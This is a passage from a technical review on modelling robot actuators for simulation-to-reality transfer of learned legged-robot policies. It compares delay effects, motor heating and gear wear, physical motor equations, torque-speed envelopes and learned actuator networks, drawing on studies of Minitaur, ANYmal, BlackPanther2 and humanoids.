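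The effects of lag and delay also add up. The stiffer joint remains stable with either a 10 ms lag or the 7.5 ms delay that Bjelonic and colleagues fitted to ANYmal. With both, it becomes unstable, because the lag reduces its delay margin to 7.3 ms. Testing the two flaws separately would not reveal this instability.

Pérez-Ventura (2025), in *The Bode Plots for Sliding-Mode Control Design*, simulated a switching controller with and without lag. The controller pushed an error towards zero at full strength, 5 units in either direction. With an ideal actuator and a time step of 0.1 ms, it held the error within 0.0006 by switching rapidly. When he added an actuator that responds like two 50 ms lags in a row and left the controller unchanged, the error swung by 0.16 either way about three times a second under a constant disturbance.

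The predicted frequency of that swing is 3.2 Hz, close to the 3.1 Hz Pérez-Ventura measured. In this system the error responds a quarter of a cycle after the push. At 3.2 Hz the two lags add another quarter, so each correction arrives half a cycle late and reinforces the error. A PD controller can avoid this if its response at that frequency is weak enough, but a switching controller applies full force in response to even the smallest error. A standing robot could tremble if it can recover from the largest swing, or fall if it can't.

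High joint gains make a PD controller behave like a switch between its torque limits. With a limit of 30 N m, a resting joint with a stiffness of 250 N m/rad reaches the limit when the target is 0.12 rad away, compared with 0.6 rad at ANYmal's stiffness. In a webinar on deploying learned policies, Kyle Morgenstein of the University of Texas at Austin said that most random commands hit a torque limit during training with such gains. He said the policy then learns from what is effectively bang-bang control and often comes out jittery. He was speaking from experience and gave no measurements.

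### Shaking on a real humanoid

A learned policy can depend closely on the absence of delay. In *SONIC-K1*, Kolesnichenko, Cardenas and Kim (2026) trained a policy to copy recorded human movements on the Booster K1, a small humanoid. They trained it without delay and with leg motors roughly twice as strong as the real robot's limits allow. On the real K1, squats and upper-body movements ran smoothly, but the legs shook during steps and turns.

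In simulation, the researchers varied one property at a time. The policy stayed upright in at least 98% of runs with 30% weaker motors, a 2 kg load, joint gains changed by up to 40%, or the robot's real torque limits. With a 20 ms delay it succeeded in 98.5% of runs, but at 40 ms, or two policy steps, success fell to 56%. A larger test with 40 ms of delay, real torque limits and sensor noise gave 76.7%, so the size of the drop depends on the test. No other change reduced success by a comparable amount.

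The researchers first tried raising the damping gain. This helped in simulation but made the real robot worse, as expected if the real loop had a delay that the simulated one lacked. They then trained the policy further with random delays of up to 40 ms, the real torque limits, slightly varied gains and a penalty for torques near the limit. In the larger test, success rose to 96.6%, and the real robot walked and turned without the earlier shaking. During a forward lunge, vibration in the leg joints fell from 0.60 to 0.37 degrees, and the share of time at a torque limit fell from 8.1% to 1.1%.

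This is good evidence that the motor model caused most of the shaking, but not that delay alone did, because Kolesnichenko and colleagues made all four changes at once. Their vibration figures also come from one run of each movement, and they did not measure the real robot's delay.

*Tune to Learn* (2026) reports that slower policies shake less, even though they hold each command for longer and so add delay. Across a wide range of joint gains, jitter spoiled 21.8% of transfers from simulation to reality when the policy ran at 100 Hz, and 5% at 10 Hz. The paper attributes this to the joints having time to settle between commands, which gives the policy fewer chances to react to a brief, unfamiliar reading and amplify it. The delay calculations above assume a fixed feedback rule, but a policy trained at 10 Hz has learned a different rule that suits its slower rate.

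### How shaking heats and wears a robot

Suppose a joint needs 5 N m to hold a leg in place. A policy could supply this on average by switching between +30 and −30 N m, with slightly more time at +30. The leg would hardly move, but the windings would produce 36 times as much heat as under a steady 5 N m, because heat grows roughly with the square of torque. On a fast drive like Tytan's, the current can follow this switching almost perfectly, so the windings receive nearly all of the extra heat.

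Heat can stop a robot quickly. Inami, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid*, taught a Unitree G1 to run for the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. In early runs, overheating protection switched off the motors after about 50 metres, and the robot fell. The team added metal plates to carry heat away and a training penalty on the squared torque of the hottest joint, but the motor electronics still warmed from 52 to 120 °C in the first 22 seconds of the 100 m race. This heat came from the effort of running, not from chattering, but it shows how little thermal margin a running humanoid has. A policy that also chattered would use up that margin sooner. Simulators rarely include motor heating, and Inami and colleagues left temperature out of both the reward and the policy's inputs because it is hard to simulate.

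Reversals damage gears because of backlash, the small gap between the teeth. When the torque changes sign, the motor crosses the gap with no load on it and strikes the opposite tooth. The G1 motor described earlier adds an inertia of about 0.01 kg m² at the joint. With an assumed gap of 0.01 rad and a torque of 10 N m, it crosses the gap in 4.5 ms and reaches 4.5 rad/s, measured at the joint. With an assumed stiffness of 5,000 N m/rad in the gears and shafts, the impact briefly loads the teeth with about 43 N m, more than four times the commanded torque. A simulator without backlash would show only 10 N m.

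The number of impacts also matters because metal parts can fail from repeated loads that they would survive once. The 12.5 Hz oscillation in the first example reverses 25 times a second, or 90,000 times an hour. If the shaking matches a natural frequency of the structure, resonance increases the loads. Pérez-Ventura lists resonance among the dangers of chattering, along with mechanical wear and thermal stress in the electronics.

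High current also lowers the battery's voltage, which reduces the torque available at speed. A 15 V battery with an internal resistance of 0.1 ohm loses 3 V when the motors together draw 30 A. This one-fifth drop in voltage reduces the example motor's standstill torque from 50 to 40 N m and its top speed from 30 to 24 rad/s. At 24 rad/s, the motor could deliver 10 N m before the drop and now delivers none. If several joints push hard at once, each can therefore be weaker than in simulation.

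### Reports of broken and worn joints

The physics of this damage is well understood, but the evidence that learned policies cause it through chattering is mostly anecdotal. Researchers who describe shaking robots seldom say whether anything broke, and counts of broken parts are rare. None of the studies here compared how long identical joints lasted under a chattering policy and a smooth one.

*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind trained 51 cm tall humanoids to play one-on-one soccer. Fast gaits and kicks often overloaded the robots' knees and broke the gears. The researchers added a training penalty for torque peaks above 5 N m at the knees, after which the gears rarely broke. They don't report how many broke before or after the change.

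They blame the impact of the feet against the ground and the ball. Chattering is an unlikely cause, because a filter smoothed the policy's commands before they reached the motors. The filter would have cut a command that switched direction at every step to about a ninth of its size. The knee damage is evidence that a policy will overload a gearbox when its reward doesn't penalize the strain, but not that an ideal motor model caused the damage.

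Other problems in the same project do seem to come from the motor model. The researchers write that because the simulation used ideal actuators, the robots' behaviour was very sensitive to the battery's charge, and the robots could play for only 5 to 10 minutes before recharging. The robots also deteriorated quickly as their hip joints worked loose and their position sensors lost calibration, so they needed regular maintenance. The researchers do not say how much of that wear came from the learned movements and how much from ordinary use of a cheap robot that often fell over.

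## The case for physical models of the motor

A real motor produces less torque on a low battery, and engineers have known the equation for this since the nineteenth century. A few short equations describe an electric motor, a datasheet lists most of their constants, and a computer can evaluate them with very little computation. If policies fail because simulated motors don't follow these equations, the obvious remedy is to put the equations into the simulator. Tan and colleagues ran an early and influential test of this idea on Minitaur.

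### Why the default motors stayed stable

They started from Bullet's built-in position control, which solves at every time step for the torque that makes this quantity zero:

Kp (q* − q_next) − Kd q̇_next

Here q_next and q̇_next are the joint's angle and speed at the end of the step. A real controller has to use earlier readings, so with large gains it can overcorrect. For example, suppose a light joint with an inertia of 0.01 kg m² is moving at 1 rad/s, and the damping gain is 10 N m s/rad. Ignoring the stiffness term, the controller applies −10 N m. If it holds that torque for 3 ms, the speed changes by 3 rad/s, leaving the joint moving at 2 rad/s in the opposite direction. The next correction is twice as large, and the speed keeps doubling at every step until the motor reaches its torque limit.

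Bullet can't overcorrect in this way. The angle at the end of a step is the old angle plus the new speed times the step length Δt. Putting this into the expression above gives

new distance from target = old distance × Kd / (Kd + Kp Δt)

For any positive gains the fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the joint gets closer to its target at every step and never passes it. With a Kp of 250, a Kd of 10 and a 3 ms step, 93% of the distance remains after each step. The joint's inertia doesn't appear in the formula, because Bullet applies whatever torque the movement needs, up to the motor's limit.

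NVIDIA's physics engine PhysX uses a similar method. An NVIDIA engineer quoted in *PD Controller Implementation in Gym API*, a thread on the company's developer forum, explains that its joint drives act like a hard constraint when the gains are very large. Isaac Lab's *isaaclab.actuators*, the documentation of the framework's motor classes, compares this method to a PD controller that acts continuously, and says it is generally more accurate than the ordinary PD formula when time steps are long. A joint whose electronics update the torque thousands of times a second is close to a continuous controller, but Minitaur's was not, because its motor controller reacted to readings that were 3 ms old.

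The default motor also affected which gait the robot learned. Tan and colleagues rewarded the simulated robot for distance covered, minus a small penalty for energy use, and let it learn a gait from scratch. Training produced a slow walk, although motors that react instantly might be expected to produce a gait too fast for the real robot. The walk also failed on the real robot. They suspect that Bullet's motor was overdamped, meaning that it resists motion so strongly that the joint creeps towards its target. The formula supports this, because with the gains above a joint needs about 40 ms to cover 63% of the distance to its target, and a stronger motor or a lighter leg would not shorten that time. After they replaced the motor model and added delay, most training runs converged on a gallop, so an idealized motor can keep training from finding good behaviour, in addition to rewarding bad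 behaviour.

### From battery voltage to torque

Minitaur's electronics control each motor by switching the battery voltage on and off very quickly, so that the motor receives an adjustable fraction of it. The new simulated motor followed the same steps:

V_motor = V_battery × (Kp (q* − q) − Kd q̇)

I = (V_motor − Kt q̇) / R

τ = Kt I

In these equations, the gains convert the position error and speed into a fraction of the battery voltage. I is the current, R is the resistance of the windings, and Kt is the torque constant, or torque per ampere. Kt q̇ is the back-EMF, the opposing voltage that the spinning motor generates. Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo DC Motor Model* shows that the same constant determines both torque and back-EMF because energy conservation requires the electrical power that goes into turning the motor to equal the mechanical power that comes out.

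*Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (Singh and Makhabel, 2026) uses these equations for MicroDuck, a two-legged robot 25 cm tall. The modeled motors have a torque constant of 0.366 N m/A and a resistance of 2.81 ohms. On a 7.4 V battery, a motor at standstill draws 2.63 A and produces 0.96 N m. At 10 rad/s, back-EMF cancels 3.66 V of the supply. The remaining 3.74 V drives only 1.33 A, and the torque falls to 0.49 N m. If many joints draw current at once, the model lowers the supply to as little as 6 V, which cuts the standstill torque by up to 19%.

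The equations still need the right constants. Singh and Makhabel's specifications list a standstill torque of 0.60 N m at 6 V, but their constants give 0.78 N m. The constants also imply a top speed of about 16 rad/s at that voltage, roughly twice the listed 76 revolutions per minute (about 8 rad/s). So a simulator with the correct equations can still have motors that are too strong and too fast. Developers can avoid this by measuring the motor. For a robotic bicycle that performs stunts, *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes measuring the torque constants on a purpose-built test rig.

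Singh and Makhabel also claim that a policy trained with standard PD motors would learn to exploit unlimited torque and fail immediately on real ones. They ran all their experiments in simulation and did not test this claim.

The Minitaur model needed one more correction because the motors' torque levels off at high current, as their iron approaches magnetic saturation. Tan and colleagues replaced the last equation with a curve made of straight segments. The simulator computes the current as before, then looks up the torque on the curve. They checked the finished model by commanding a motor to follow a sine wave, and the simulated and real movements agreed.

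### Measuring the delay

To measure latency, Tan and colleagues sent the motor a voltage spike lasting one time step, just enough to make it twitch. They then timed the delay between sending the spike and the sensors reporting the twitch. This gives the latency of the whole loop, including communication in both directions, without measuring each part separately.

Minitaur has two such loops. The PD controller runs on a small microcontroller next to the motors, with a delay of 3 ms. The policy runs on a more powerful computer, with a delay of typically 15 to 19 ms. A single delay for the whole robot would have been wrong for at least one loop.

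In simulation, the researchers stored sensor readings with their times and gave each controller an earlier reading instead of the current one. If the required time fell between two stored readings, they interpolated. For example, with readings stored every 6 ms and a delay of 15 ms, the controller receives the average of the readings from 12 and 18 ms ago.

### The test on Minitaur

Tan and colleagues then compared three ways of training Minitaur to trot:

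| Simulator used for training | Random pushes in training | Result on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Default motors, no delay | No | Poor |
| Default motors, no delay | Yes | Poor |
| New motor model and measured delay | Yes | Close to simulation |

For each row, they trained 100 controllers with different settings and random seeds. They picked the three with the highest simulated return, ran each three times on the robot, and averaged the nine runs. The top controllers in all three groups did well in simulation. The second row matters most because it shows that training controllers to recover from pushes did not make up for an inaccurate motor model and missing delay in the simulation.

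Picking the top three of 100 policies by simulated score probably made the default simulator look worse than picking at random would have, because a policy can score well by exploiting the simulator. But developers usually choose policies this way, so the test reflects normal practice.

The comparison changed the motor model and the delay together. Tan and colleagues report that controllers trained without either one did not work on the real robot, but they give no figures. The study is therefore strong evidence for the two corrections combined but weaker evidence for each alone. Early trotting policies trained in the better simulator, with pushes, still transferred only some of the time. They became reliable after the researchers reduced the policy's inputs to four readings of the body's tilt and rotation.

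The final trot ran at about 0.50 m/s in simulation and 0.60 m/s in reality, and the gallop ran at 1.34 m/s in simulation and 1.18 m/s in reality. The learned gallop used 35% less power, and the learned trot 23% less, than gaits hand-tuned by experts at nearly the same speeds.

### Torque-speed envelopes

Minitaur's motor equations also limit the torque available at high speed. Many simulated robots have no such limit because their description files give each joint one maximum torque and one maximum speed, and the simulator allows both at once.

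mjlab's example motor, with its standstill torque of 50 N m and top speed of 30 rad/s, shows how much difference this makes. Its electronics also cap the torque at 25 N m to prevent overheating. The motor can produce the full 25 N m up to 15 rad/s, and above that speed the back-EMF sets a lower limit. Mechanical power is torque times speed, so the motor's maximum power is 25 × 15 = 375 W.

At 24 rad/s, the real motor produces 10 N m of torque, or 240 W. A simulator that only caps torque at 25 N m would deliver 600 W at that speed. Near 30 rad/s, where the real motor has almost no torque left, the simulator would deliver almost 750 W, twice the most that the real motor can produce at any speed. Rewarding a policy for running fast strongly favors using this extra power, because sprinting requires torque in legs that are already moving quickly.

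When the motor brakes the joint, the back-EMF adds to the supply voltage instead of opposing it. So at 24 rad/s, the example motor can drive the joint forward with only 10 N m but slow it down with the full 25 N m.

In *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Shin, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a policy for KAIST Hound, a 45 kg quadruped, without the motor envelope, then ran it in simulation with every torque clipped to what the motors could produce. Below 3 m/s the clipping made no difference, because the policy never commanded more torque than the motors could deliver. From 4 m/s the average reward fell. With the envelope included in training, the real robot reached 6.5 m/s on a treadmill, though it also had lighter feet and its training used a new reward for a symmetrical gait.

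This fits Bjelonic and colleagues' conclusion that the available voltage and current limit Tytan's hip motor only at high speed. An envelope therefore helps little when a robot walks slowly, and delay is likely to matter more.

The envelope also applies to the motor rather than the joint. On KAIST Hound, turning the hip also turns part of the knee's gearbox, so the knee motor's speed depends on both joints. The simulator has to convert joint speeds and torques into motor speeds and torques, clip them to the envelope, and convert them back. *Comparative Study on Agility, Efficiency, and Impact Absorption of Bipedal Robots* (Kim, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a simulated robot whose knee, ankle and toe motors all help to straighten the knee.

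Fixed limits can also be too strict. According to *ZEST* (2026), which trained several robots to perform athletic movements, the torque available at the ankle of the humanoid Atlas varies with the ankle's angle, and fixed limits greatly underestimate it. For continuous backflips by the quadruped Spot, the simulator also had to include the robot's power management. Spot adds up the power its motors would draw and reduces some of their torques if the total is too high. An envelope for each joint would miss this, because every motor could be within its own limits while their total power was too high.

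*Booster Lab* takes a simpler approach. It measures the torque-speed curves of the Booster T1's motors, finds the point on each curve where torque begins to drop, and uses the torque and speed at that point as the simulated motor's limits. For the knee, these are 60 N m and 12.57 rad/s. The simulated motor therefore never produces more torque than the real one can, but the policy also can't use the higher speeds that the real motor can reach at lower torque.

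### The sprint record of 2026

A straight-line envelope is itself an approximation, and Tao and colleagues found that it was too generous for a robot near its top speed. Their 36.5 kg quadruped BlackPanther2 has brushless motors, whose electronics control two components of the voltage. One drives the current that produces torque. The other lies along the rotor's magnetic field, and simple models assume that it is zero. In a spinning motor under load, however, the inductance of the windings creates a voltage in that second direction too. The electronics have to balance it using the same limited supply:

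v_d² + v_q² ≤ (0.95 V_bus / √3)²

Here v_q is the voltage component that drives torque, v_d is the other component, and V_bus is the supply voltage. With the robot's 60 V supply, the total voltage available is about 33 V. If the back-EMF takes 25 V, the simple model leaves 8 V to drive current. If the inductive voltage is also twice the voltage across the resistance, the full equation leaves 5.9 V, and the torque is 27% lower. The loss grows with speed, so the simple model is most inaccurate during a sprint. Tao and colleagues also reduced the torque at high currents to account for magnetic saturation, using a curve fitted to measurements.

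They then trained versions of the policy with parts of the method removed and compared them in a second simulator with realistic limits:

| Motor model in training | Choice of speed commands | Top speed (m/s) | Pitch and roll (full method = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed torque cap | Random | 9.4 | 0.88 |
| Fixed torque cap | Near current speed | 11.0 | 1.21 |
| Straight-line envelope | Near current speed | 11.7 | 1.07 |
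| Refined envelope | Random | 11.0 | 1.45 |
| Refined envelope | Near current speed | 12.4 | 1.00 |

The straight-line envelope recovered half of the speed lost with a fixed cap, and the refined envelope recovered the rest. But the way training chose speed commands mattered as much as the motor model. The full method kept each new command within 1 m/s of the robot's current speed. Choosing commands at random instead reduced the robot's speed by 1.4 m/s, the same amount as removing the envelope.

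The comparison may somewhat favour the refined envelope. If the second simulator's limits came from the same motor model, only the full method was trained on the limits it later faced, which makes the hardware results important. The real robot reached 13.2 m/s on a treadmill and 11.65 m/s outdoors, where it ran 100 m in 11.67 seconds. Tao and colleagues describe this as a world record for a four-legged robot. Its outdoor top speed was 6% below the 12.4 m/s it reached in simulation, and its motors' torques and speeds closely matched the simulated ones even near their limits. In their comparison with earlier work, two learned controllers on other robots lost 32% and 39% of their speed between simulation and the outdoors. But only the full method ran on the real BlackPanther2, so the hardware results don't show how much of the speed came from the motor model.

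Tao and colleagues prefer equations to a neural network trained on motor data because a network blends several physical effects into one function that is hard to interpret. With equations, a designer who changes the battery can update one number. The equations also apply at speeds the robot has never reached, where a network would have no training data.

### Motor models in current simulators

Tan and colleagues had to write their own motor model, but most widely used simulators now include one. The physics engine MuJoCo added motor and sensor delays in February 2026 and a DC motor model in April, according to its *Changelog* (2026). PhysX has a built-in performance envelope for joint drives, and NVIDIA's *Articulation Joint Drive Performance Envelope* explains how to set its values from a datasheet.

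These models differ in ways that can matter to a learned policy. With mjlab's example motor turning at 24 rad/s, their formulas give different limits:

| Motor model | Driving torque (N m) | Braking torque (N m) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 25 | 25 |
| PhysX envelope | 10 | 10 |
| Isaac Lab DC motor | 10 | 25 |
| MuJoCo DC motor | 10 | 25 |

The PhysX envelope limits braking torque the same way it limits driving torque, so a fast-moving simulated leg may brake less strongly than a real one. This error is safer than that of a fixed cap, because it gives the policy too little torque rather than too much.

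A motor class can limit torque with an envelope and still respond instantly. Isaac Lab's DC motor does this, while its delayed PD controller has no envelope, so a user who wants both a delay and an envelope has to combine the two classes. Isaac Lab's simplest motor class also ignores its setting for maximum motor speed, for compatibility with older versions. Delays and envelopes are easier to combine in mjlab, because its delays work with any of its motors. NVIDIA's *Newton Actuators* describes a similar design for the newer Newton engine, in which a command passes through an optional delay, then a controller, then one or more torque limits.

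MuJoCo's DC motor is the most detailed of these. It computes torque from voltage, as in the Minitaur study, and can add inductance, friction that depends on recent movement, and heating. The heating option matters for policies that run motors hard, because copper's resistance rises by about 0.39% per degree. Heating the windings by 100 °C therefore raises their resistance by 39% and cuts the standstill torque at a given voltage by 28%. But Google DeepMind lists several effects that the model leaves out, including the drop in torque per ampere at high current. Minitaur needed a correction for this drop, so anyone repeating the study with this motor would still have to add one.

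A motor model can also improve the reward. Kim and colleagues used theirs to estimate their simulated biped's power consumption, and penalized that instead of the usual sum of squared torques. At 1.33 m/s the robot used 260 W, of which 126 W was heat in the windings. Some policies still settled into postures that overloaded particular joints, so the researchers had to add a separate penalty for sustained torque.

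### Joints that are hard to write equations for

The main objection to physical models is that many joints contain more than a motor. Hwangbo and colleagues trained a network on measured data because a hand-built model did not match ANYmal's series elastic joints well enough. Shin and colleagues say such joints are hard to model partly because they behave nonlinearly and partly because information from manufacturers is missing.

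Missing information can be a problem even for simple motors. Tan and colleagues worked with direct-drive motors, yet they took a robot apart to weigh and measure its pieces and consulted its manufacturer, Ghost Robotics, about how the microcontroller's PD controller worked. Few buyers of a commercial robot can do all of this. Google DeepMind warns that the gains in a motor's firmware often have unknown units, so users may have to find the equivalent values by experiment.

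The equations above do not apply to hydraulic joints, which have no windings or back-EMF and whose force depends on oil pressure and the flow through valves. WildCat, a hydraulic quadruped, ran at about 29 km/h years before most electric robots could, but Tao and colleagues note in passing that such machines respond slowly and are complicated to model. They did not test a hydraulic robot.

The objection is strongest against models built from datasheets alone. The motor models that helped ANYmal walk in Bjelonic and colleagues' comparison were also physical, but the researchers fitted the constants to recordings of the assembled robot. A few measured numbers may be enough to approximate a spring or gearbox that is too complicated to model from first principles.

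## The case for actuator models learned from data

The torque of ANYmal's series elastic joints depends on the speed of the motor behind the spring and on the internal state of the drive's controllers, and the robot's main computer receives neither. One published model of these joints has nearly a hundred parameters, which its users must measure or take from data sheets. Hwangbo and colleagues estimate that building such a model for ANYmal takes at least three weeks, even starting from a very similar published one.

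They argued for learning the relationship instead. A neural network can learn from recordings of the real joint which torque follows which commands, so nobody has to describe the electronics, firmware, gears and spring in between. They called this an actuator network. Its input is the joint's recent history, which contains clues to some of what the sensors miss. For example, the motor has probably had time to wind up the spring if the joint has been far from its target for the last 20 ms, but not if the target jumped a moment ago.

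### Four minutes of recordings

The network takes six inputs for each joint: the position error and the joint speed now, 10 ms ago and 20 ms ago. These pass through three layers of 32 units, and the output is a torque. The network has only about 2,400 adjustable weights, so evaluating it for all twelve joints takes 12 microseconds. The joint's angle is not an input because the drive behaves the same way at every angle.

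The history has to reach back further than the total delay in the joint, or the input will lack the command responsible for the present torque. But using many closely spaced readings makes the network more likely to overfit, learning quirks of the recordings. The researchers chose three readings by checking the error on data held out of training, which took less than a day.

The training data came from a simple controller that moved ANYmal's feet along sine waves, with amplitudes of 5 to 10 cm and frequencies of 1 to 25 Hz. The feet kept touching and leaving the ground, as in walking, and people pushed the robot to add variety. Recording twelve joints 400 times a second produced more than a million samples in under four minutes. Every sample included the measured joint torque, which the network was trained to predict.

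| Typical torque error (N m) | Actuator network | Ideal actuator model |
|---|---|---|
| Sine-wave motions kept out of training | 0.740 | 3.55 |
| Walking and running under learned policies | 0.966 | 5.74 |

The torque measurement has a resolution of only 0.2 N m. The second row is the more useful test, because a learned policy moves the joints differently from the sine-wave controller. The network's error was 31% larger there, perhaps because some of the motion was unlike its training data. But the ideal model's error also grew, by 62%, even though it has no training data, so the learned gaits were probably harder to predict for other reasons too.

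### Training a policy with the network in the loop

Hwangbo and colleagues kept ordinary physics for the rest of the robot, since its rigid links and ball bearings closely follow known laws. The simulation repeats four steps:

1. The policy takes in the robot's motion, its recent joint history and the commanded walking speed, and outputs a target angle for each joint.
2. The simulator calculates each joint's position error and stores it with the joint's speed.
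3. The actuator network converts the current and stored values into twelve torques.
4. The physics engine applies the torques, calculates the contacts with the ground and finds the robot's next state.

After many repetitions, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy but leaves the actuator network unchanged. The simulator ran at nearly 500,000 steps a second on a personal computer, and the network took about half of the computing time.

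The network replaces both the PD formula and the motor model, because the recorded torques already include the PD controller's effect. This simplifies the simulator, but changing the gains substantially requires new recordings.

The actuator network was not the only precaution. The researchers trained each policy on 30 versions of ANYmal, with link masses varied by up to 15%, and added noise to the joint speeds. They also found, as Seyde and colleagues did later, that strong penalties on effort teach a robot to stand still. They therefore began with the penalties at 30% of full strength and raised them gradually, using the rule

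k_next = k^0.997

where k is the fraction of full strength. By this rule, the penalties reach 90% after about 800 rounds of training. The robot first learns to walk and then learns to do so economically.

### The comparison with hand-built models

The researchers then repeated the training with two other actuator models, changing nothing else. One was the ideal model, and the other was an analytical model that ran the drive's actual controller code with constants from experiments and design files. They had spent more than a week tuning the analytical model's latency, damping and friction by hand to match recorded torques.

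Under both policies, the real ANYmal fell before completing a single step, and its limbs shook violently. The ideal model had no delay, but the analytical model included several, all tuned on real data. Hwangbo and colleagues suspect this tuning could not work because the spring's response time varies with the size of the movement.

This is strong evidence that the learned model made the difference on this robot, but weaker evidence against physical models in general. A week of hand-tuning may not find the best constants, and the researchers do not report how accurately the analytical model predicted torque. Bjelonic and colleagues did get an ANYmal to walk with a fitted physical model.

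### Speed, tracking and recovery from falls

With the actuator network, the policies transferred without further training. In one test, ANYmal received a new random walking command every two seconds for half a minute. The researchers compared the learned policy with the best conventional controller for the same robot:

| Average during the test | Learned policy | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|
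| Error in walking speed (m/s) | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| Error in turning rate (rad/s) | 0.174 | 0.278 |
| Joint torque (N m) | 8.23 | 11.7 |
| Mechanical power (W) | 78.1 | 97.3 |

Some of this advantage comes from posture rather than the actuator model. The learned policy walked with its knees 10 to 15 degrees straighter, which takes less torque, and the conventional controller would have fallen much more often in that posture.

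A policy trained for speed reached 1.58 m/s in simulation and 1.5 m/s on the robot, beating the robot's previous record of 1.2 m/s. It used the motors' full 40 N m of torque and their top speed of 12 rad/s. The real motors could match the simulated ones at these limits, so commanding the limits was not an exploit here.

Another policy learned to stand up after a fall. It worked on its first attempt on the hardware, but it didn't succeed every time until the researchers relaxed the limits on joint speed. ANYmal then got up from all nine random poses they placed it in, including one that was nearly upside down and others with the robot lying on its own legs.

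The policies kept working unchanged for more than three months, even though engineers changed the weight of the robot's equipment by about 2 kg and installed a drive with a spring three times stiffer than the original. A policy that still works after such changes does not need an exact model of every joint. The analytical model therefore probably failed because of a specific error, most likely badly modelled delay, rather than general inaccuracy.

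### Policies that leave the data

The main weakness of a learned model is that it can be badly wrong in situations unlike its training data. If the network overestimates the torque that an unusual sequence of commands produces, the policy may learn to use that sequence. This exploit resembles those that an ideal motor model allows, but it is harder to anticipate because nobody has documented the network's errors.

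Hwangbo and colleagues found that the simulated joints oscillated unnaturally, even during training, when their recordings covered too narrow a range of frequencies. They therefore drove the feet at frequencies up to 25 Hz.

Widely spaced readings cause a separate problem with fast motion. An oscillation at 100 Hz repeats every 10 ms, so three readings taken 10 ms apart all fall at the same point in its cycle. To the network, the joint appears to be steady. A policy that runs 200 times a second can produce exactly this oscillation by alternating its target at every step. The researchers partly solved the problem with a smoothness cost:

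cost = 0.5 k Δt ‖τ_now − τ_previous‖²

Here τ is the list of joint torques, Δt is the time step and k is the gradually increasing factor from before. Because the difference is squared, swinging one joint from +30 to −30 N m in a single step incurs ten times the penalty of spreading the same change evenly over ten steps. The penalty steers the policy away from high frequencies but does not improve the network's predictions there.

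The clearest measurements of such exploitation come from simulators that learn the motion of the whole robot. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes attempts to rebuild one for ANYmal D, a later version of the robot, from 10,000 recorded moments of walking. The rebuilt simulators were accurate on recordings kept out of training. Policies run in them fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes of a physics simulation. The situations and commands these policies produced were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of a policy from the method's original developers. None of the recordings included a fall, so the simulators had no examples of one to learn from.

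An actuator network limits this because the physics engine still handles balance and contact, so a robot that leans too far falls over in simulation whatever the network predicts. But the audit shows that a low error on held-out recordings does not make a model safe to train in. This applies to actuator networks too, because people chose the recorded motions and the policy may produce different ones during training.

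*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (2026) compares a purpose-built hydraulic model with three kinds of neural network on five walking runs of a real robot. The hydraulic model predicted torque more accurately in every run, which the paper attributes partly to the networks' trouble with unfamiliar data. Hwangbo and colleagues had listed hydraulic joints among those too complicated for accurate equations, but this result shows that complexity alone is not enough reason to prefer a network if engineers understand the joint's physics.

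### Networks with memory

Giving the network a memory avoids the need to choose which past readings to include. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, modelled ANYmal C's actuators with an LSTM (long short-term memory) network. It receives only the current readings and keeps a running summary of earlier ones. They trained a policy for rough ground in under 20 minutes, with 4,096 simulated robots learning at once. The real robot climbed and descended stairs with no filter between the policy and the motors.

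Rudin and colleagues report that the actuator network's stability, rather than the physics engine's, limited their simulation to time steps of 5 ms. They did not compare the LSTM with the 2019 design, so their results show that the LSTM is good enough for walking but not whether it is better.

The policy trained by Rudin and colleagues also worked without the joint history that Hwangbo and colleagues had found essential for learning to walk. Rudin's team tried several ways of giving the policy a memory, and none improved its final performance. Hwangbo's team had suspected that the history helped their policy detect when a foot touched the ground. Rudin's policy had other information that may have made up for this, including measurements of the terrain around the robot.

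Learned actuators have since become standard tools. ANYmal's manufacturer, ANYbotics, uses an LSTM version, and Bjelonic and colleagues think ANYbotics probably trained it on more than the four minutes of data used in 2019. Isaac Lab offers both LSTMs and networks without memory alongside its physical motor models. In Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.actuators.actuator_net*, the class for networks without memory follows the 2019 design but extends the DC motor class. It can therefore apply that motor's speed-dependent torque limit to the network's output, which prevents impossible torques but does not correct timing errors.

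### Joints without torque sensors

Most commercial robots cannot measure joint torque, so they cannot supply the data that Hwangbo and colleagues used. Estimating torque from motor current works for some joints, but not for those with harmonic drives, which are compact gearboxes whose friction and lag make the joint's torque differ from the motor's. Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, which used a robot arm mounted on a 60 kg Unitree B2 quadruped.

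Instead of predicting the full torque, their network adds a correction to the simulated motor's torque so that the simulated arm moves like the real one:

next real state ≈ simulator(state, τ + δτ)

Here τ is the torque sent to the real joint and δτ is the network's correction. Nobody knows the right correction in advance, so the network learns it by reinforcement learning. Each training run starts the simulated arm at a random moment in the recordings and replays up to 20 seconds of recorded torques with the corrections added. The network earns reward when the simulated joint angles match the real ones. Long replays matter because small errors build up, and a correction that works for one step may become unstable over thousands.

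Fey and colleagues sent the arm square waves, sine waves and about five minutes of random torques instead of recording a trained policy, so that the data would cover more than one style of movement. They gave the network the last 100 ms of position and speed errors and used the same network for every arm joint.

They then trained throwing policies for the arm on a fixed base, using six versions of the simulator. With the default simulator, the real arm strayed so far from the intended motion that it failed to throw the ball. Randomizing the joint properties led to unstable behaviour, even when the policy could estimate them as it moved. Fitting friction and inertia, or using a network like Hwangbo's trained on torques estimated from current, produced throws that looked promising in simulation but transferred less well. The correction network produced the longest real throws and the smallest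 difference from simulation.

This test shows that a learned model can work without good torque sensors. It doesn't show that corrections beat the original method on a robot that has them, because the current-based network had poor torque data to learn from. A robot without torque sensors also doesn't have to use a neural network, since the physical motor model of Kovalev and colleagues needs only joint motion too.

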